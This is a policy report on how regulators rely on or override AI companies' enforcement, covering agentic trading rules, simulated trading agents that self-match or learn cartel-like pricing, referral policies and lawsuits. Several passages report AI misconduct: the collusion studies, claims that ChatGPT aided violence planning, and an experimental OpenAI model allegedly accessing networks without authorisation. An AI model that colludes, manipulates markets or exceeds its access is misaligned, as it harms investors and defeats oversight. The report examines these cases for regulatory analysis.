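A vendor that supplies trading algorithms must enroll with an exchange, and its algorithms must be registered there through a broker. The exchange gives each registered algorithm an ID, which must appear on all its orders. If an algorithm causes problems, the exchange can find all its orders, whichever customers sent them, and stop them with a kill switch. A US exchange that noticed the same problem might see orders from hundreds of unrelated customers at several brokers.

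| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The broker registers, but the customer's algorithm does not | Exchanges register vendors' algorithms and customers' faster ones |
| Label on orders | No exchange-issued ID for each algorithm | Algorithm's ID, or a general tag for slower customer-built ones |
| Broker's relationship to an outside vendor | Set by contract; Robinhood disclaims supervision | Broker is the principal and the vendor acts as its agent |
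| Quickest way to stop a bad algorithm | Each broker blocks its own customers' orders | The exchange can block every order with that ID |

SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the vendor as its agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The broker must also handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading and monitor its API for prohibited activity. An Indian broker would therefore find it hard to take Robinhood's position that a connected algorithm is the customer's business. The EU markets authority, ESMA, similarly holds investment firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from others, according to Ren and colleagues.

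India's rules are less clear for a general-purpose model like Claude. SEBI distinguishes algorithms whose logic users can see and reproduce from "black box" ones. The vendor of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm and register it again if the logic changes. Nobody can write down the full logic of a language model, and its provider may update it often. If Anthropic counted as the vendor, it might have to register Claude again after every update.

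But a customer could argue that the algorithm is their own, since they wrote the instructions. Customers need to register their own algorithms only above a speed limit, which the exchanges initially set at ten orders per second. An AI agent that decides once a minute is far below that limit, so its orders would carry only a general tag. The same agent could therefore face the strictest or the lightest treatment, depending on who counts as its author.

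### Congress asks about AI developers

On June 23, 2026, seven House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). In the question that deals most directly with AI companies, the lawmakers asked what "obligations and liability exposure, if any" these companies bear when their agents help retail investors trade autonomously.

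The lawmakers complained that AI companies have operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework" even though their systems make or enable important investment decisions. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an investment adviser, and whether either would have to act in the customer's best interest. They also asked whether Congress needs to give the SEC more power.

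It is hard to say under existing law whether the agent's developer must register as an investment adviser. An investment adviser is, broadly, someone paid to advise others about securities. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of a genuine, impersonal investment newsletter did not have to register. An agent that reads a customer's portfolio and picks a stock to suit it is much more personal than a newsletter. But its developer may charge the same subscription whether or not the customer asks about stocks, which makes it harder to say that the customer is paying for investment advice.

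The lawmakers also asked whether using an outside agent changes any of a broker's obligations, including supervision, record-keeping and getting customers a good price. One of those obligations, Regulation Best Interest, applies when a broker recommends an investment. Robinhood can plausibly argue that it recommends nothing when a customer's own agent picks a stock. The argument is weaker for an agent that Robinhood builds into its app and supplies with data, although the agreement for employee testers stated that the agent's output was not a recommendation.

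The lawmakers also worried that agents trained on similar data might all react to the same news in the same way, making prices across the market more volatile. A broker's pre-trade check covers one account at a time, so it would not detect this pattern. The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology, which the agency had withdrawn in June 2025.

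They asked for written answers by July 31. The SEC had published no reply by August 13, according to the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), and it appears not to have published one by early December. The SEC may have answered privately, but AI companies and brokers still have no public statement of its view.

### What happened in 1,680 simulated sessions

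Regulators might not need to settle all these questions if brokers' checks could stop agents from misbehaving. TradeGauntlet, the simulator described earlier, offers some evidence. In November 2026, Nandi and colleagues reported 1,680 sessions with two Anthropic models (1,440 with Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Sonnet 5.5). They gave the models only lawful tasks. In half the sessions the model had to buy 40 lots of a stock cheaply, and in the other half it acted as a market maker.

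Every minute, the model received the current orders, its own trades and the reason for any rejection, then submitted its next orders. The researchers varied the instructions, the pre-trade checks and how strongly prices reacted to orders. They replayed the same market conditions with different checks to separate the effect of a check from luck.

The models triggered conduct alerts in only 15 sessions. Every alert was a self-match in a market-making session without pre-trade checks. The table compares market-making sessions that had no checks with those that had the full set. The last column gives the average number of lots the model both bought and sold, a rough measure of how well it did its job.

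| Model and instructions | Checks | Sessions | Sessions with a self-match | Lots bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, task only | None | 30 | 10 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5, task only | Full | 30 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with conduct reminder | None | 30 | 2 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with conduct reminder | Full | 30 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5, task only | None | 120 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5, task only | Full | 120 | 0 | 14.0 |
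| Haiku 5.5, with conduct reminder | None | 120 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Haiku 5.5, with conduct reminder | Full | 120 | 0 | 10.5 |

The checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by 15%, averaged over both sets of instructions, but most of that drop probably had little to do with self-matches. Of the 89 Sonnet orders that the checks rejected, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels the model could use at once, and only 16 would have traded with the model's own orders. A broker that wanted only to prevent self-matches could probably do so with a much smaller loss of two-sided trading, although the researchers did not test that check alone.

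The one-sentence conduct reminder helped Sonnet without clearly reducing its trading. It made Haiku trade about 2.8 fewer lots per session and had no detectable benefit, since Haiku rarely traded with itself. A broker that asked every customer to add the same reminder might therefore help some agents and hinder others.

FINRA generally treats accidental self-matches as genuine trades, but it requires brokers to have procedures to prevent a pattern of them when the orders come from the same algorithm or related algorithms in the firm's own trading.

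### Why zero alerts do not prove compliance

The table shows zero self-matches because the checks rejected every order that would have caused one. Any model would have had the same count, however badly it behaved in other ways, so the zeros are not evidence of good behavior.

Nandi and colleagues proved that the same problem affects one of their alerts for large orders. The full checks stop an account from displaying more than twice a reference quantity on one side of the market, but the alert goes off at three times that quantity, so orders that pass the checks can never trigger it. A broker that reports zero alerts to FINRA should therefore also report how many orders its checks rejected and why.

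Alerts can also miss misconduct because they cover only certain patterns. TradeGauntlet checks for self-matches and three kinds of suspicious order sequence, but not for insider trading or false rumors, and it does not assess intent. Nandi and colleagues found that some manipulative order patterns can escape fixed rules like these. A detector trained on examples did better, but it wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker.

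The samples are also too small to rule out rare alerts. In the buying task, neither model triggered an alert in the 300 sessions without checks. Even if those sessions had been independent, which they weren't, the true alert rate could still be as high as about 1%. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent customers ran one such session, a 1% rate would mean 1,500 alerts.

### Could agents collude without an agreement?

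TradeGauntlet tested one agent at a time, but the agents of Robinhood's customers trade in the same markets, and some could in principle learn to cooperate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) studied such cooperation in two simulated markets. In one, agents set the price of a product, and in the other, they traded an asset whose true value only they knew.

Traders with the same private information earn more together if they each trade less, because heavy buying raises the price for all of them. If two traders in this market formed a cartel, each would trade about a quarter less than in normal competition, and their profits would be 12.5% higher. But each would be tempted to cheat by trading more, so a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheating.

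Tran and Yu therefore tested how agents respond to cheating, as well as looking at prices and profits. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared the other agent's response with what it did in the original. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and the researchers make one charge 1.63, the other should cut its price too if it is enforcing a cartel.

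The results show that profits can be misleading. After training against copies of itself, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B made about 1.15 times the competitive profit in the trading market, as much as a cartel would. But when one copy cheated, the other did not react. The model had learned to order an amount equal to the value given in its prompt, and it did the same when it traded alone.

In the pricing market, Tran and Yu trained the same model against an opponent that copied its last price and, separately, against one that kept undercutting it. Both kinds of training produced agents that earned nearly the full cartel profit when paired with themselves. Agents trained against the copier ignored a forced price cut. Some agents trained against the undercutter matched the cut, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10% cut unprofitable. An investigator who looked only at prices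 and profits could not have told the two kinds of agent apart.

Larger models that received only a prompt rarely punished cheating. Only one of nine, GPT-5.2, did so in the pricing market, and only two of its eight sessions produced cartel-like prices. GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level in the other market. Most agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one, so an agent's notes are also weak evidence of what it will do.

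Both studies used artificial markets, and Tran and Yu trained only small models. The studies can show what agents can do and which tests would reveal it, but they do not measure how often agents spoof, trade with themselves or collude in real markets.

Collusion between customers' agents would be hard for any one company to detect. Suppose one agent runs on Claude and trades through Robinhood, and another runs on ChatGPT and trades through Public. Anthropic and OpenAI each see one agent's prompts, and each broker sees one customer's orders. An exchange might see both sets of orders, but it can't see the prompts. None of these companies can tell from its own records whether the agents are responding to each other, following the same news or using similar rules.

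A regulator could demand records from all five companies, but the records would show only what the agents did, not how one would have reacted if the other had cheated. To learn that, investigators would have to rerun the agents. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of models on their own system, the copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls. For models they reached through OpenAI's API, the figure was only 23% to 45%. Investigators would therefore need many reruns to tell a real reaction from chance, and the provider would need to have kept the model version the customer used.

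## How do regulators rely on AI companies' enforcement?

Government agencies can't normally read people's conversations with an AI model unless the provider hands them over, and they rarely know which ones to ask for. So agencies rely on the companies in four main ways. They let a company respond first, require it to report on its work, act on cases it sends them, and treat it more leniently if it has a good compliance program. So far these arrangements cover violence and child abuse much better than fraud or trading abuse.

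### Letting the company respond first

Anthropic and OpenAI can ban a scammer without a regulator's permission. The CFTC routinely checks the cases Kalshi drops, but no US agency does the same for these companies. Their usage policies forbid fraud, so regulators' reliance on company enforcement easily covers it, though each company alone decides how much evidence it needs before it acts or calls the police.

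A Canadian case shows how much can depend on that decision. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had discussed gun violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). In February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account only after her name became public.

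Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. They told the company to change its safety protocols or face legislation, The Logic reported. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had, several months earlier, relaxed its criteria for contacting the police, and that it would refer the same account under the new criteria. OpenAI apparently hadn't applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. In March, Solomon asked the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not warning the police.

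California requires chatbot companies to plan how they will respond to users in crisis, but leaves the companies to carry out those plans. Under SB 243, a 2025 law, chatbot platforms must have protocols for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts (California State Assembly, 2026). Another bill, AB 1988, would require a chatbot companion to pause after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the April version. A human moderator would then review the conversation, according to the California State Assembly. The moderator would follow the company's own policy. Neither measure deals with fraud.

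### Making companies report on their work

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets outsiders see some of how a company moderates content and accounts. A company that stores users' content must let people report illegal material, give reasons when it restricts a user's content or account, and generally publish an annual moderation report. If it also makes users' content public, it must usually offer a free appeal that isn't decided by software alone. These rights would help with many of the complaints about unexplained bans described earlier.

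The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only parts of a chatbot service, such as certain features of Claude.ai. For those features, Anthropic uses its own detection and takes reports from users. It also works with an outside search provider to block web addresses that lead to illegal material.

The DSA treats a scam published through a covered feature as illegal content, and the EU's reporting template has a category for scams and fraud. A scammer's private request to translate a message probably falls outside the covered features, and an order that an agent sends to a broker almost certainly does too. The DSA also lets a company remove "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as mass-produced scam ads, without giving the scammer a reason.

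Other laws require companies to report incidents. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them for failing to do so. These include deaths, serious damage to health and serious harm to property. A large fraud might count as harm to property, but the Act's definition refers to an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system. A scammer who gets good translations from a model that works normally may not have caused either.

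California's frontier-model law, SB 53, comes closer to mentioning fraud. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include harm from a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses. One of the listed causes is a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft by false pretenses if a person did it.

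An autonomous agent that swindled people out of more than $1 billion would therefore count. The "Date Bait" scammers seemed to be taking in thousands of dollars a day. At $10,000 a day, they would need about 274 years to reach $1 billion, and this part of the law still wouldn't cover them because people were directing the scam.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Does it cover fraud by a customer? |
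|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | None; regular reports on moderation | Only in covered features |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Possibly, if the harm to property is serious |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only in a catastrophe |
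| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Only in a catastrophe, as in California |

None of these incident laws is designed for ordinary trading abuse. An agent that spoofed a thinly traded stock and made $20,000 would not come close to California's threshold.

Legislators have proposed wider reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would have the state's attorney general set up a way for AI companies and the public to report safety incidents. The bill was in a Senate committee in February. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would make chatbot companies publish digital safety plans. A company would have to describe any protocol it has for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often it alerts them, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act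 (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that this would require companies to publish policies and statistics, not to report each incident.

The Canadian bill would also cover some deception. Its seven categories of harmful content do not include fraud, but companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional. The Chinese studio that advertised its AI dating personas as human could have broken that rule, if its apps were large or risky enough for the law to cover. The duty would fall on the chatbot's operator, which in that case was the studio rather than Anthropic.

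### When a company must report a user

A referral is a report of suspected misconduct that a company makes to the authorities without being asked. US federal law requires online services to make a referral when they know about apparent child sexual abuse material. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined several hundred thousand dollars.

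The law does not require companies to search for the material, but many do. According to Anthropic, most of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 came from the matching described earlier, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming or trafficking.

Banks and brokers have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions. The $5,000 threshold for brokers' confidential reports to the Treasury Department usually applies to banks too. Both normally have 30 days to file, and the law protects them if the customer sues over the report. In the EU, brokers and trading venues must also report orders they suspect are manipulative, even if the orders are never executed, which makes the duty well suited to catching spoofing.

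No comparable US law appears to require model providers to report suspected fraud. The statute behind the Treasury reports covers banks, brokers, casinos, pawnbrokers and travel agencies, but not companies that sell access to AI models. Concealing a federal felony is a crime, but courts require an active step to hide the felony, so a provider does not commit this crime just by banning a scammer and staying silent. An agent platform could come under the Treasury rules if it began transmitting customers' money itself.

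The EU requires companies to report some crimes, but not ordinary fraud. Under the DSA, a company that stores users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear how far this duty applies to private conversations with a chatbot. Australia has gone further with a 2025 law that lets the government choose which industries must share information about scams with the regulator. The first candidates, which did not include model providers, were banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms such as social media.

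Suppose a scammer uses Claude to write messages and has the victims pay into a bank account. The bank must report the payments if it becomes suspicious, but it can't see the messages. Anthropic can, but it doesn't have to report them. US law also protects banks and brokers when they share suspicions with each other, but that protection doesn't cover model providers.

A provider may still choose to refer a fraud case, as OpenAI did after it found the scam network in Cambodia. But US law may limit what it can hand over. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of private messages and allows voluntary disclosure to the police only in certain situations, such as a life-threatening emergency. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that the company found inadvertently, but a provider that runs a fraud classifier might struggle to argue that it found the evidence by accident. It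 could instead rely on an exception for protecting its own rights or property. Courts have not settled whether the Act applies to chatbots.

### What six companies disclose about referrals

Because providers have so much discretion, users depend on published policies to know when a company might report them. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, October 2026) examines 27 public documents from six US companies and proposes eight criteria, based partly on the rules that allow therapists and email providers to break confidentiality. A referral should concern serious harm, and normally the harm should be imminent and the target identifiable. A person should review the case, using factors that the company has disclosed in advance. The company should send the case to a suitable recipient, pass on only the necessary information, and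 explain its procedure to users. The last criterion applies only to governments and limits how far they can use the conversation to punish the user.

Three of the researchers separately judged each company on the criteria that apply to companies. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and they decided the rest by majority. No company disclosed the specific facts that determine whether it makes a referral, and none promised to tell the user afterward. The table summarizes the grounds the researchers found, and its last column is about whether those grounds would cover fraud.

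| Company | Stated grounds for disclosure | Could they cover fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; its privacy policy adds property and violations of law | Only under the privacy policy |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies; crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | Yes, if one of them is the victim |
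| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies and fraud prevention | Yes |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Probably, but it names no recipient |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property or personal safety | Probably, but it names no recipient |

OpenAI did best on several criteria. It was the only company to state that trained staff decide whether to make a referral, and the only one to limit referrals to imminent risks to others. The second result depends on which OpenAI document takes precedence. A safety notice sets the narrow limit, but the privacy policy lets OpenAI share data with governments for much broader reasons. Cheon and colleagues gave precedence to the notice. If the privacy policy prevails, no company has limited its referrals in this way.

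The study covers only what companies publish, so their internal rules may be more precise. Companies already publish more about government requests. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and 20 requests for other account data. Anthropic supplied data in response to nine of the 22. Apart from child-safety reports, its half-yearly figures do not count the people it reported on its own initiative.

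### Should companies refer more users to the police?

On September 26 and 27, 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had used Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews report that Cheon and colleagues cite. Cheon and colleagues could not confirm that she had been indicted or tried.

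Anthropic may have prevented an attack if she meant it, but if she was venting, it turned a private outburst into a criminal case. Some laws against threats also require that another person receive the threat or be able to see it, and it is unclear whether words typed only to an AI model meet that requirement.

The Tumbler Ridge case is the best argument for more referrals. Banning the attacker did not keep her off ChatGPT or prevent the shooting, and police might have been able to do more. Supporters of a legal duty also point to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision by the California Supreme Court. The court held that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most US states now recognize some version of this duty, according to Fortune (2026). Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that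 a duty to protect or warn would clarify the law on AI companies' liability.

But a therapist usually knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a model provider may have only a few pages of text from a stranger. The provider also has to sort real threats from fiction, jokes and anger among hundreds of millions of users. A duty modeled on *Tarasoff* might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because it depends on an identifiable victim and OpenAI has not published what she wrote.

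More referrals could also discourage people from seeking help. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots. The risk seems greatest for people with suicidal thoughts, whom a police visit may harm. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

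Cheon and colleagues propose a compromise that would normally allow a referral only when death or serious injury is imminent and the target is identifiable. They would make an exception if someone had taken concrete steps, such as buying a gun for an attack, but had not named a date or place. A person would first have to confirm that the user intended to attack and could realistically do it. Someone who wrote "I want to kill them" in anger, with no sign of preparation, might get a suggestion to seek counseling instead.

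This is a sensible standard for violence, but it would rule out most fraud referrals, because Cheon and colleagues do not think a risk to property alone justifies one. Fraud needs a different test, because a scammer who keeps daily records of victims and payments is documenting acts rather than confiding dark thoughts, and the victims may still be losing money. A provider could require evidence of real victims or payments before making a referral, which would protect a novelist writing about a scam.

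Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt someone and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A new regulator would also issue guidelines on when to notify the national police about a person who may kill or seriously harm someone, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. These guidelines would leave companies more discretion than US law gives them over child abuse material.

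Critics worry about how companies would use that discretion. In an Epoch Times opinion piece, an advocacy group argues that unclear obligations and large penalties would give AI companies "every incentive to avoid non-compliance". Parliament could still change the bill. In early December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

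### Lighter penalties for good compliance

Regulators also encourage private enforcement by going easier on firms that take it seriously. In 2012 the US Justice Department prosecuted Garth Peterson, a former Morgan Stanley executive in China who had evaded the bank's internal controls against corruption. It took no action against Morgan Stanley, partly because of the bank's compliance program. The bank had trained Peterson on the anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him at least 35 times to obey it.

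The CFTC has offered similar leniency in its own markets. In February 2025 it published a scale of penalty discounts of up to 55% for firms that report their own violations, cooperate and fix the problem. A broker that discovered it had failed to supervise customers' agents could benefit from a policy like this if the CFTC had jurisdiction over the trades.

Some AI laws take a company's precautions into account too. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage crime. A company has a defense if it finds its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a federal framework for managing AI risks. According to DLA Piper, Bill C-34 would let a company defend itself by showing due diligence, and the regulator would consider the company's compliance history when setting a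 penalty.

This kind of credit matters only to a company that could otherwise face a penalty. The Texas law does not hold a developer liable when another person misuses its system, so Anthropic would not be penalized under that law for a customer's scam even without a good fraud-detection program. But FINRA requires Robinhood to supervise trading. Robinhood was fined $26 million in 2025, partly for failing to detect manipulation, so better surveillance could have saved it money.

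## When do regulators override AI companies' enforcement?

A government overrides a private enforcer when it replaces, reverses or goes beyond the enforcer's decision. It can punish a user whom the company only banned or failed to notice. It can also sue the company over weak safeguards, restrict the service, or press the company to permit something its policy forbids. The largest recent overrides of AI companies had little to do with fraud or trading abuse.

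| Override | Example | What set it off | Legal basis | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish the user | Fine on Steve Kramer | Robocalls with a fake Biden voice | Caller ID law | $6 million fine in 2024 |
| Sue the company | Eight states against OpenAI | Alleged harm to users and misleading safety claims | State consumer protection laws | Suits filed in October 2026 |
| Restrict the service | Order on two Anthropic models | Another company's findings about the models | Export controls | Lifted after 18 days |
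| Press the company to permit a use | Defense department against Anthropic | Refusal to allow two military uses | Two procurement laws | One ruling for each side |

### Fining the man behind a fake Biden call

The CFTC's penalty against George Santos added to one from Kalshi, but an AI company's ban may not reach the offender at all.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. He had paid Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software from the AI company ElevenLabs. Within days, ElevenLabs suspended the account used to make it.

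The suspension did not affect Kramer, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, fined him $6 million that September. It also reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had carried the calls and vouched for the caller ID. The FCC did not fine ElevenLabs.

The calls displayed another person's number, so the FCC could rely on a ban on falsifying caller ID with intent to cause harm and didn't need a law about AI. Most fraud by AI users is likewise already illegal, but finding the person responsible is hard. Kramer lived in the US and publicly admitted organizing the calls. The "Date Bait" scammers probably worked from Cambodia, and an account ban may be the only sanction people like them ever face.

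In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Those charges required different proof, so the acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states also object to OpenAI's work on agents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

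The suits rely on consumer protection law. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Model providers have no general legal duty to police their users, but if OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe and knew otherwise, a state could win without showing that any law required a particular safeguard.

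OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It added that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Having safeguards doesn't fully answer a claim of deception, because a company can have better protections than its competitors and still overstate them. But OpenAI has a point about industry-wide rules, since eight courts could order eight different sets of changes to the same product, and none of those orders would bind Anthropic or Google.

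The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to award civil penalties and damages. Xinhua reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A court could fairly easily order a clearer warning or a stricter age check, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a company had proved that a model was aligned, since researchers don't agree on how to prove it.

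Florida had sued first, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General (2026) named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, so the total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. If it found one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum would be $1 billion. States have already succeeded with similar claims against social media companies. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

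States can also demand information without suing. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states sought answers about an experimental OpenAI model. The coalition alleges that in July 2026 the model gained unauthorized access to several computer networks, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. There was no customer to ban, because the complaint was about OpenAI's own model.

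### Why the FTC dropped its order against Rytr

The eight states accuse OpenAI itself of misleading people. It is harder to hold a company responsible for fraud that its users commit with a general-purpose tool, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken both sides on whether to do so.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving people the means to deceive consumers and of unfairly offering a service that could generate reviews "without regard for accuracy". Rytr settled, and the final order, dated December 16, 2024, banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

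A year later, Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr on December 22, 2025 (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, 2025). The vote was 2–0, and Rytr agreed. The commissioners concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint did not describe a violation of the law.

They listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

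- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers pass on to consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive people.

Rytr had not written any deceptive marketing material for its customers, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a genuine review for the customer to edit. The FTC had pointed to records showing that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it had not alleged that Rytr knew these users were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews. The commissioners also found no adequate evidence of the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires.

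The lack of evidence that anyone published a fake review is a good reason to doubt the original case. Ferguson's broader argument in his dissent, that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, is less convincing because Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, had records of what its users generated. Few people could honestly review a thousand products, so a user who generates reviews of that many could give a provider reason to look further, although the volume wouldn't prove fraud because the user might be testing the software.

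The FTC's third situation also puts AI companies at legal risk in clear cases. If OpenAI had read the message in which a "Date Bait" user gave their occupation as "scammer", and had still kept the account open, it would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to know about the fraud.

Politics influenced the reversal as well as law. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation", and the Rytr order was the first the agency set aside under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The commissioners cited no new facts about Rytr. No court ruled on the theory behind the order, so a future commission could revive it with better evidence. The reversal doesn't bind state attorneys general, so it wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI against them. When it announced the reversal, the FTC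 said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not a US national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models. The ban covered foreign employees of US companies, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains. The next day, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check every customer's nationality.

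The White House's export controls on Anthropic addressed the risk posed by its models, not fraud by its customers. Officials were worried about national security and believed Amazon's findings proved them right, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A senior White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. Some of the people who lost access had been using the models to protect computer systems.

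Two weeks later the department let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and both models returned on July 1.

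Export controls normally limit the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. They can also apply inside the US, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the order extended these laws to merely using a model.

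That is a difficult fit because a customer who chats with Fable 5 receives its answers, not the billions of numbers that make up the model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog on executive power points out that answers the model has not yet written do not exist, and that the department's own guidance does not count potential access to them as a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the relevant category.

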